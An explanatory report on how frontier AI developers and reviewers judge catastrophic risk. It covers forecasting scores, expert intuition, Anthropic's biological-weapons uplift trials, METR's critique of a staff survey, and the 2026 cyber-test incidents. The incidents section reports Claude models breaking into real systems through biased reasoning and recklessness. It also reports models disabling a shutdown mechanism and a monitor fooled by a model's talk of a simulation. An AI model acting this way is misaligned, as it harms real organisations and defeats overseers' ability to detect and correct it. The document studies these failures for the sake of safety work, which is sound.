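# How frontier AI researchers form and communicate judgments of catastrophic risk

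## What a judgment of catastrophic risk is, and when expert intuition can be trusted

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The researchers who build and test them also have to judge their catastrophic risk, the chance of harm on a very large scale. They may judge whether a given model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the technology as a whole could end in disaster. These judgments influence whether a company releases a model, holds it back or adds safeguards, and they also reach investors, legislators and the public. Researchers have no base rate to work from, because no catastrophe of this kind has happened. They have test results, incidents that fell well short of catastrophe, arguments about how one could happen, and intuition from working with the systems every day.

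Much of the published work comes from four organisations. Anthropic, a US company, develops the Claude models. OpenAI, also a US company, develops ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. METR is a non-profit that tests frontier models and reviews developers' claims about them from outside. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) is a non-profit that collects probability forecasts from specialists and generalist forecasters and studies how good they are.

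Definitions of "catastrophic" vary widely. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, use the word for harm that affects roughly a tenth of the world's population, some 800 million people, and from which humanity could still recover. They call harm beyond recovery existential. Anthropic gives no number and uses the word broadly for the most severe harms, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. Readers can learn little from an estimated probability of catastrophe unless they know which event the estimate refers to.

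### Three claims about danger

People who call AI dangerous may be making any of three claims. An *ability claim* is about what one model can do, such as explain how to produce a toxin. A *deployment claim* is about what is likely to happen when people use that model, given its safeguards, its users and the people who want to misuse it. A *technology claim* is about AI as a whole over years or decades, including models from every developer and models that nobody has built yet.

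In its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had high levels of biology and chemistry knowledge, but rated the risk that its models would help individuals or small groups obtain known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible". Its reasons included filters that screen conversations in real time, vetting of the users it exempts from those filters, and controls against theft of the model. A reader can agree with Anthropic about both the model's knowledge and the level of risk, and also doubt that AI as a whole will probably cause a catastrophe, perhaps because they expect safeguards and public-health defences to improve as fast as the models do. That reader can, without contradiction, accept an ability claim while rejecting both a deployment claim and a technology claim.

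Showing that a model cannot help with a weapon rules out a catastrophe by that route, but showing that it can help is much weaker evidence that a catastrophe will happen. Jackson and colleagues describe capabilities as sources of risk rather than risks in themselves, because harm also requires a person with the intent, a vulnerable target and a chain of intermediate steps that all have to succeed. Sometimes testers can neither establish a dangerous ability nor rule it out. OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August 2026 because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, as Axios reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

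Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) makes the gap between ability and outcome explicit for one danger, misalignment, which roughly means a model acting on aims that its developer would reject. For each type of misalignment, Anthropic multiplies three quantities:

expected harm = probability that it occurs × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts this as true by definition and doubts that anyone can measure the factors. That is a fair objection to using the formula to calculate risk, but the formula still helps show how a deployment claim can change while the model stays the same. If the unprevented share rises from 1% to 10%, expected harm rises tenfold. Something similar happened from May 2025 to April 2026, when Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on its contractor traffic, according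 to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The February rating fell within that period. Contractors are a narrower group than the public, so the gap may have added little risk, but whether it added any did not depend on the model's knowledge of biology.

Outside reviewers sometimes make the same distinction. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) dealt with models that speed up AI research. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

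Claims about the technology as a whole also need their own evidence. Anthropic rated misalignment risk as low in the August report, but that rating covers only present models, as thezvi notes. Six weeks later, the company planned to warn investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026). The two statements are compatible because the rating applies to a handful of existing models over a short period, while the warning is about where the technology may go and gives no probability.

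### Subjective probability, calibration and the Brier score

A person who calls a risk "low" usually has a rough number in mind. That number is a *subjective probability*, a figure from 0 to 1 that expresses how strongly the person expects something, whether or not they have frequency data. One example is the much-disputed p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Grey and Segerie point out that there is no standard method for calculating it.

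A single probability estimate is hard to fault. If a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance and it happens, the forecast may still have been sensible. With many forecasts, we can check the forecaster's *calibration*, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. About one in ten of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 10% will happen.

Calibration alone sets a low bar. In a town where it rains on half of all days, a forecaster who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated and of no use to anyone. The *Brier score*, which the weather forecaster Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also gives credit for telling the wet days from the dry ones. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome:

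BS = (1/N) × Σ (fᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, fᵢ is the probability given to event i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.1 scores (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 if the event happens and (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 if it does not. In the rainy town, the forecaster who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. A colleague who says 0.9 on half the days and 0.1 on the other half, and is calibrated on both, scores 0.09.

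Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to announce the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has probability p and announces f. Their expected score is p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f², which simplifies to (f − p)² + p(1 − p). Only the first term depends on f, and it is zero when f equals p, so announcing p gives the lowest, and therefore best, expected score. Someone who believes 10% expects a score of 0.09 from announcing 10%, 0.10 from announcing zero, and 0.25 from announcing 50%.

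The Brier score, where lower is better, helps little with rare events. If one researcher gives a catastrophe a 1% chance each year and another gives it 10%, they score 0.0001 and 0.01 after a quiet year, and the first looks better. But a quiet year was 99% likely on one view and 90% likely on the other, so it favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.1. Ten quiet years in a row favour it by a factor of about 2.6, which should not settle an argument between people who began far apart. Extinction forecasts are even harder to score because nobody would be left to record an extinction, so the lowest estimate gets the best score whenever anyone is able to calculate one. Forecasters can earn good Brier scores on frequent, near-term questions, and AI experts have something of a track record there, but trusting their estimates of catastrophe on that basis requires assuming that skill on those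 questions carries over.

### When intuition earns trust

When an expert has no scored record, the usual reason to believe them is their expertise. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein tried to work out when that is a good reason. Klein had studied fire commanders, who typically thought of a single course of action, imagined carrying it out, and went ahead if it seemed to work. Kahneman was more skeptical of intuition and had spent much of his career documenting errors of judgment. As a young man, he had assessed officer candidates for the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. He still felt certain even after statistics from the training school showed that his assessments had almost no predictive value.

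Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. Both accepted Herbert Simon's view that skilled intuition is recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back stored information that supplies the answer. This view implies two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must be regular enough to contain valid cues, which are signs that someone could in principle identify and that have a stable relationship to later events. The expert must also have the chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid, unequivocal feedback.

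Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could spot infants with life-threatening infections before the blood tests turned positive, though at first they could not explain how. When interviewers took them through particular cases, the nurses identified the cues they had used, several of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. Stock picking does not meet the regularity condition, because any public sign of a rising price would already have moved the price. Long-range political forecasting doesn't meet it either, and the experts Philip Tetlock followed did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Poker does meet it, despite the uncertainty of each hand, because good players come out ahead over many hands even though they lose plenty of them.

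Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein use Robin Hogarth's term "wicked" for environments where this happens, and repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who had hunches about which patients would develop typhoid. He checked each hunch by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands, so he infected the patients and his predictions came true.

They add that expertise is usually uneven. An auditor may be excellent on accounts receivable and poor at detecting fraud, and neither the auditor nor an onlooker can easily see where the skill stops. Confidence doesn't show where it stops, because confidence tends to depend on how consistent the available information is. A person can therefore be very sure on little evidence, as long as that evidence is consistent.

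Their work synthesizes earlier research rather than reporting a single decisive experiment, and they acknowledge that others had anticipated many of the conclusions. Still, the agreement has lasted. In *Expertise in Decision Making*, a later handbook chapter, Larrick and Feiler describe a clear consensus that expertise emerges only under specifiable conditions.

### How judgments about AI measure up

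Claims about what a model can do come closest to meeting the conditions for trusting expert intuition. A researcher who expects a model to fail at a task can often test that the same day. For its pre-release assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, an interview with an Anthropic staff member and ten business days of direct access to the model. People who get that much feedback should develop some skill at predicting what the next model will be able to do.

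Even here, the basis for judgment has become weaker. Anthropic wrote in its August report, in a passage quoted by Axios, that it was less confident than before in one of its assessments because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". Once every new model passes a test, researchers learn nothing more from the result. Models also keep changing, so a feel for last year's model may not transfer to this year's, unlike the patterns a chess master learns, which stay valid for life.

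Researchers get almost no feedback on deployment claims. An actuary can check a flood model against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues observe that AI risk modellers have nothing comparable, because the catastrophes have not occurred and the near misses are poorly documented. They add that waiting for the outcomes would defeat the purpose of the modelling.

Near misses might serve as a substitute if researchers heard about them promptly. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during security tests. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's first scan, of roughly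 141,000 transcripts, missed it, and staff found it only in August, after they came across further transcripts while assembling material for METR. Anthropic had already published its rating of that model in February. Knowing about the incident might not have changed the rating, but the people who wrote the rating had no chance to learn from the incident.

Periods without incidents are also ambiguous. Suppose a researcher warns that a model is dangerous, the company tightens its safeguards, and nothing happens. The researcher concludes that the safeguards worked, while a sceptical colleague concludes that there was never much danger. Both can learn little from the outcome because it fits either conclusion, although the warning did not cause the harm it predicted, as the physician's hunches did in the typhoid ward.

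Expert intuition is least trustworthy for technology claims. These claims concern a single long historical process that no one has been through before, so experts have had no chance to practise. They also resemble long-range political forecasts, which Kahneman and Klein say are made in an environment of close to zero validity.

Frontier researchers are therefore most likely to err when they move from one kind of claim to another. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a financial analyst who can judge a firm's commercial prospects but has no special skill at telling whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, a researcher who has spent three years correctly predicting what models will be able to do can easily feel as confident predicting what people will do with them, but may not be as skilled at it.

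A gut feeling that the risk is low has no better foundation than a gut feeling that it is high. Outsiders are no better placed to judge, since Tetlock's experts did as well as the newspaper readers. The argument also applies only to intuition, not to explicit reasoning. Some steps in a sequence leading to catastrophe do have specialists who get good feedback, such as the microbiologist who knows how often a laboratory procedure fails, or the security engineer who sees attempted break-ins every week. Their hunches about their own step deserve weight even when nobody's hunch about the whole sequence does.

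In other fields, the standard remedy for weak intuition is a statistical formula. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, most of them in clinical psychology and medicine, in which formulas beat human judges in 63, did about as well in 65 and did worse in 8. The formulas' advantage came largely from giving the same answer whenever they were given the same case. But a formula needs a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases and conditions stable enough for it to remain valid, and AI catastrophes provide none of these. Klein's *premortem* requires less. Before a team commits to a plan, its members imagine that it has already ended in disaster and take two minutes each to write down why. The leader reads out a reason first and the others follow, which gives people a way to voice doubts that organisations tend to suppress once a decision is under way.

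## Deciding from tests and incidents whether a model is dangerous

Developers usually judge a model's dangers before they release it, when they have little evidence beyond test results. Most follow roughly the same steps. Researchers choose a way harm could occur and name the ability a model would need to contribute to it. They test for that ability, allow for what better prompting or tools would add, compare the result with a threshold, and decide. Every step takes a good deal of judgment. Anthropic's decision in May 2025 to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards is a useful example because the company published much of its reasoning.

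### From test results to a decision on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's safety policy defines AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), a model needs ASL-3 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. ASL-4 applies to models that can substantially help state programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic concentrated on biological risks, especially those with the largest consequences, such as pandemics. It ran no chemical tests of its own and relied on a US government agency for nuclear ones. These choices are defensible, but they depend on a prior judgment about where a catastrophe is likely to come from.

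It is hard to name the ability that would make a model dangerous. Building a biological weapon takes many steps, and some depend on tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn in a laboratory and that a chatbot may be unable to teach. The experts Anthropic surveyed generally thought tacit knowledge was important, though some suspected that others overstate it as a barrier. If they are right, a model that can write a good plan is much more dangerous. Anthropic's tests did not settle this, and the company acknowledged that it was unsure how the help measured in a test translates to the real world.

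Its most direct test was an *uplift trial*, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25%. People using Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, an uplift of 2.53× over the control group, and those using the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 42%, an uplift of 1.70×. All the participants made critical errors.

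Anthropic had judged that an uplift of 2.8× or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5× or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, but Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. This caution was reasonable because the uplift would have been about 2.9× if the control group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, and Anthropic reported a margin of ±13 points on that average. No model could have reached the 5× threshold in this trial, since even a perfect score would be only 4× the control average. However, Anthropic also had an alternative criterion based on raw uplift.

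A low score can also mean that the testers failed to get the best out of the model, which is called *elicitation*. Anthropic's testers gave the models search and biology tools, studied their failures and rewrote the prompts. Where possible, they also used versions without safety training, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. They tested several snapshots from the training process and gave the decision-makers the scores that any snapshot had achieved. Unexpectedly, the final models scored higher than the versions without safety training on one long virology task. Testers cannot know how much more a more ingenious user will get out of the model six months later, so they have to decide how large a safety margin to leave.

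The other results were mixed. On two long virology tasks, Anthropic took a score below 50% to rule out the dangerous ability and a score above 80% to rule it in, and planned to test further if the score fell in between. Opus 4 scored 83% on one and 72% on the other. It outperformed experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, far below the threshold of 27. An older model had outperformed them on 18. Deloitte's biosecurity staff tested the models for three days and reported that they substantially increased risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also made critical errors that would have stopped many would-be attackers.

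Anthropic gave no formula for combining these results. Sonnet 4 scored in the middle zone on both virology tasks. Those scores alone would have called for more testing, but the company concluded from all the evidence that the model did not need ASL-3. One internal team wrote a report on the findings, a second team criticised it, and the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, made the decision.

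Anthropic had not determined that Opus 4 had passed the ASL-3 threshold, but it could not rule out that further testing would show it had. It described the stricter safeguards as precautionary and provisional. It did rule out ASL-4 for the model.

One of the tests, a difficult set of virology questions with images, had already stopped being useful. Experts average 22.1% on it, and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under the less strict ASL-2, scored higher. Anthropic called the test saturated. This matters because most of its tests were *rule-out* tests. A model that fails such a test probably lacks the dangerous ability, but a model that passes may or may not have it. Finding out requires a *rule-in* test, one hard enough that passing is good evidence of danger. That typically means a trial with human participants, which is slower and more complex. As the easier tests saturate,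 developers have to rely more on opinion, including the impressions of outside specialists and, for Claude Opus 4.6, a survey of Anthropic's own staff.

### "Shown to be dangerous" and "cannot be ruled out"

A developer can sensibly add safeguards to a model that it thinks is probably harmless. Suppose it gives probability p to the model being over the threshold. Safeguards cost c whether or not they turn out to be necessary. Releasing a model that is over the threshold without them does harm h on average, and safeguards would prevent a share s of that harm. They are worth having when

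p × s × h > c, or equivalently p > c / (s × h)

If the harm is 100 times the cost of the safeguards and the safeguards prevent half of it, adding them is justified when the probability that the model is dangerous is above 2%. Nobody has good figures for the harm from biological weapons or the share that safeguards would prevent, so developers cannot use this formula to make the decision. But because even a low probability can justify safeguards, outsiders can infer little from "we are adding safeguards" about how dangerous the developer believes the model to be. Anthropic's decision to add safeguards to Opus 4 would have made sense at a probability of 10% or of 60%, and the system card gives neither figure.

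A finding of "cannot be ruled out" also depends on the quality of the testing. A developer that has run few tests, or whose tests have all saturated, cannot rule out much about any model. If every new model gets the same precautionary label, people can no longer use it to tell which models are more dangerous.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer for a user. It rated the product "High" for biological and chemical capability under its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy. For biological risk, "High" means that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI wrote in the system card that it had no definitive evidence of this and was taking a precautionary approach. The reasoning is close to Anthropic's, but the wording is easier to misread. Anthropic applied the safeguards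 while leaving open whether Opus 4 had crossed the line. OpenAI applied the label itself as a precaution, so a reader who sees only the word "High" may take it for a finding.

Keeping a model off the market usually costs a developer more than adding safeguards, so by the same reasoning, justifying it should take a higher probability of harm or a greater harm. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it withheld the model from general release because of its hacking ability and gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Days later, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published results that support Anthropic's claim about the model's ability. Mythos Preview solved 73% of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges and was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a whole corporate network, according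 to BeInCrypto's *Claude Mythos Cracks 73% of Expert Cyber Tasks*. These results are weaker evidence of how the model would fare against a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published on the day of the announcement, also rated the risk from the model's own misalignment as "very low, but higher than for previous models". This rating is consistent with withholding the model, because the main worry was what people might do with it.

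The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first published only a much smaller version, because it feared that people would use the full model to produce deceptive or abusive text on a large scale. It released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had based its original decision mostly on samples of the model's writing and on arguments about how people might use it. That decision now looks too cautious for GPT-2 itself, since anyone can download far more capable models and GPT-2 is not known to have caused serious harm. The broader worry about machine-written deception has proved better founded.

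### Misaligned or misinformed: the incidents of 2026

Researchers have to interpret a model's behaviour to judge what it will do of its own accord, because tests of ability don't show this. The four incidents in which Claude models got into real outside systems during security tests gave researchers an unusual amount of behaviour to interpret. Each model was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, which involves retrieving a hidden piece of data from a mock target. Its prompt included the false statement that it had no internet access, and set no limits on where it could look.

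Anthropic changed its interpretation of the incidents within six weeks. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, because the models arguably had good reason to think that everything they encountered was simulated. McKerchar's *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, a post for the security company Sophos, also treated containment as the main lesson. At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) identified two alignment problems in addition to the security failure. In September, Anthropic judged that the models had shown two kinds of misaligned behaviour, *biased reasoning* (interpreting evidence in ways that justified carrying on) and *recklessness* (a willingness to keep pursuing the task even when this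 could cause harm). The company also regretted making strong claims in July about what Claude believed "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

Researchers have good reasons to be slow to call a model misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes ten cases of alarming behaviour that turned out to have more innocent explanations. In one, models working through mathematics problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, even when their instructions forbade it. This looked like self-preservation, but it stopped once researchers made clear that the shutdown instruction took priority. Because the post collects these cases to make a point, they don't show how often an innocent explanation is the right one. The post also proposes a strict definition, under which a harmful action is misalignment if the system knew it was violating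 the user's intent, and a mistake if the system did not realise it was causing harm.

The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. This gap does not prove bias, because the fresh copies saw each item without the earlier context, and a model that has been told it is in a simulation has some reason to interpret the same evidence differently.

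The results of a second experiment are harder to dismiss. Anthropic resumed runs from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its harmful plan, after adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, much as before. It always abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the system was live on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22% of runs.

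That last result gives some support to the misinformed reading, since the model stopped once it was told the truth. But it had carried on while acknowledging that the target might be real, and a hunter who fires at a shape that might be a person is reckless even if he would have stopped had he known it was one. On the strict definition, Mythos 5 may only have made a mistake, but Anthropic's term "recklessness" does not require the model to have known that the target was real. Anthropic's evidence that it did know is weak. Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words picked up a hint that the environment was real in 19% of the steps where Mythos 5 called it simulated, but these tools can produce false explanations, and Anthropic considers the results inconclusive.

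Claude Opus 4.7 seems to have acted on a different false belief, that it had permission. When asked during replays of its incident whether the target was a real company, it said yes 89% of the time, but 75% of the time it also said that it had authorisation. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to its behaviour. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate of action against the target from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining action was only reading. A firmer note from the operator cut the rate to zero. But the model hardly examined its belief that it had permission, raising the question of authorisation in only 1.5% of replays. When researchers asked who had granted the authorisation, it conceded every time that it had none.

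The explanation that the model was misinformed fits an internal research model best. That model spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, wrongly concluded that it was not, and stopped its attack when it recognised a real company. When Anthropic replayed the episode from just after the original target had gone offline and offered the model a way to abandon the exercise without penalty, the model always accepted. Its original decision to stop may have been lucky, though, because in replays from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten steps only 5.5% of the time.

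A separate incident at UK AISI is a useful check because the institute had given Mythos 5 internet access deliberately, not through a misconfiguration. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model still took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test in simulation for the institute. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies and recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence of an alignment failure, even when the model's reasoning mentions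 a simulation.

In all such replications, a model that concludes it is in a simulation is right, which makes the absolute rates hard to interpret. Comparisons between models are more informative. In Anthropic's simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, against 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. If misleading circumstances fully explained the behavior, models facing the same kind of scenario should have behaved more alike. The newer models may be better aligned, or they may be better at noticing a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about which explanation is right.

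Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. It released the other, which its staff found more usable, and now calls leaving out those exercises a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained with more of the exercises averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model. Anthropic did not find a single root cause of the misbehaviour, and its researchers sometimes disagreed about what the evidence meant. METR has agreed to investigate independently. The Decoder reports that METR wants such investigations to establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause.

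The misconfiguration explains how Mythos 5 reached real systems, but recklessness is the better explanation of why it kept going.

 

UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) similarly says of the institute's own case that test environments must prevent harm no matter how a model behaves, and that the model's behaviour still needs explaining.

The incidents support only a limited conclusion about catastrophe. They are evidence that a model can do real damage while pursuing a task someone gave it, but very little evidence that a model would plot against its developer, since Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise. They also weaken the argument that a clean audit means low risk, because Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misalignment this severe.

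A record without major incidents is reassuring only to the extent that people have looked for them. METR (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The January incident had not yet been discovered at that point. It happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR's statement about public use, but it shows that an incident can go unnoticed.

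Anthropic has since searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This result is weaker because Claude did part of the reading. When Anthropic tried one of its Claude-based monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it accepted the model's talk of a simulation and judged that no real harm was occurring. With the model's reasoning about a simulation removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The wider search did at least find all four known incidents again.

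## Asking the staff who use a model what it can do

When a model has saturated the tests meant to rule out a dangerous ability, its developer can still ask the staff who use it what it can do. They see it succeed and fail at real tasks, some far longer than any test. In February 2026, Anthropic relied mainly on this kind of evidence to judge whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace one of its own junior researchers.

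The ability to do AI research matters because a model that has it can help build its successors. Anthropic feared that progress might then become too fast for its methods of assessing and reducing risk. It also treated skill at AI research as an early warning of models that could do dangerous research in other fields. Its policy at the time set a threshold, called AI R&D-4, at the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. A model that could do most of that researcher's short tasks would not meet the threshold, because the job also requires carrying out long projects competently.

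### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

In one of the saturated tests, the model had to make a piece of low-level code run faster. Anthropic treated a 300-fold speedup as equivalent to 40 hours of expert work, and Opus 4.6 reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, the software that gives a model tools and organises its steps. With the standard scaffold, it scored less than half as well. A better scaffold might therefore bring out abilities that nobody had yet seen.

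Anthropic asked sixteen of its technical staff whether the model was more than 50% likely to become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher in their field with three months of improvements to scaffolding and tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do the job.

Several of the five who disagreed with the majority had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with this one. Some doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help, or reported that it had barely sped up their own work. Anthropic contacted all five and concluded that each either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It published the result as 0 of 16.

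The staff also said the model missed simple solutions, had trouble revising a plan given new information, and lost track of context in large codebases. Yet several thought it had enough raw power for the job, and said it sometimes finished a week's work in under a day with some guidance. The staff's estimates of how much it raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100% (a doubling) and a mean of 152%. If everyone gave a figure and only one person said 700%, the mean without that person would be about 115%.

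Anthropic had set no pass mark in advance. It expected that a model past the threshold would get many positive answers from most or all parts of the company, and even the first set of answers fell short of that. Still, it called the case for ruling out the ability "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also prepared the report on misalignment risks that its policy requires for a model past the threshold, so a mistake would have made little difference to the safeguards. The judgment about the threshold mattered more in the February *Risk Report*, where Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as very low, mainly because of the survey.

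### METR's objections

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) criticized almost every stage of the survey. Its most damaging criticism was that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so a person who thought replacement almost impossible had to choose the same answer as one who thought it almost 50% likely.

The survey's wording also leaned towards a negative answer. The safety level at stake was in the title, and the first line described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The crucial question was in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR considered this a minor problem. The effect cannot have been overwhelming, since five people still gave the unwelcome answer.

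METR also classed the follow-up as a minor issue. People may feel more pressure to play down a risk in conversation than on a form, though METR, which saw only summaries of the conversations, had no reason to think that Anthropic had pushed anyone hard. Even without pressure, the follow-up was biased because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers pointed to danger. If some of the other eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up could only lower the number of worrying answers. Contacting all sixteen would have removed this bias.

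One of the five never directly answered the question, even after Anthropic followed up. The company told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no. METR objected that Anthropic had treated a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. The survey had also asked about "modest" improvements in scaffolding, but Anthropic left the word "modest" out of its report. METR called this omission "minor", but it matters more than that because the coding test had just shown how much an unusual scaffold could add. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and dropped them from an updated version of the review.

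METR had two further objections that would apply however good the survey was. Anthropic used AI research as a stand-in for all research because it assumed models would become dangerous there first. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted Anthropic to argue for it explicitly. METR also pointed out that a model can greatly accelerate AI research without fully automating it. If models did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, progress could become dangerously fast without replacing any researchers.

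METR proposed several repairs:

- Offer an answer such as "very unlikely (<1% chance)", or let people enter any percentage.
- Survey more people, and report how long each had used the model and with what access.
- Word the questions neutrally.
- Track other signs of acceleration, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency and spending on research.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but thought the published evidence inadequate to show it and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone. Its own tests of the model persuaded it, as did months of public use without a credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a risky field of research. The lack of reports is fairly good evidence here because a model that could replace researchers would be valuable to thousands of companies, which would have little reason to overlook it. It would be weaker evidence about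 rare misbehaviour, which can easily go unnoticed.

### What sixteen answers can show

If all sixteen staff privately put the chance of replacement at 40%, they would have given the same answers as sixteen people who put it at 1%. The survey is consistent with any probability from 0% to 50%, which is too wide a range for decisions about safeguards. In the earlier example, where the harm was 100 times the cost of the safeguards, a probability of just over 2% was enough to justify them.

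The small sample adds a separate uncertainty. If a share q of all technical staff would answer yes, the chance that sixteen people picked at random all answer no is (1 − q)¹⁶. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest share that a unanimous survey leaves reasonably open:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 0.17

Even if all sixteen answers agree, up to about 17% of staff could disagree, at 95% confidence. With fifteen answers the bound is 18%, and getting it down to 1% would take about 300 unanimous answers. The first set of answers, with five dissenters, is consistent with anywhere from about 11% to 59% of staff dissenting. These figures also overstate the survey's precision, because they assume random selection. Anthropic deliberately included people from general research channels and maintenance roles because earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users, whose work may be unusually easy to automate,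 though heavy users also know the model best.

The 17% is a share of people, not the probability that the model qualifies. Each person answered about their own field, so a yes from one and a no from another could both be correct. Colleagues who use the same tools and read the same internal messages also tend to make the same mistakes.

A made-up example shows how much shared mistakes can weaken the evidence from a survey. Suppose that if the model did qualify, each person would have an even chance of noticing, independently of the others. The chance that all sixteen would miss it is 1 in 65,536, so a unanimous no would nearly prove that the model did not qualify. Suppose instead that there is a 20% chance that the whole group underestimates what three months of tooling can add. A model that qualified would then get sixteen noes at least a fifth of the time, so a unanimous no could favour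 "does not qualify" by a factor of five at most. Someone who started at 30% would end up at about 8%, still above the 2% in the safeguards example. Asking 300 people would hardly help, because they could all make the same mistake.

### How well people judge AI's effect on their own work

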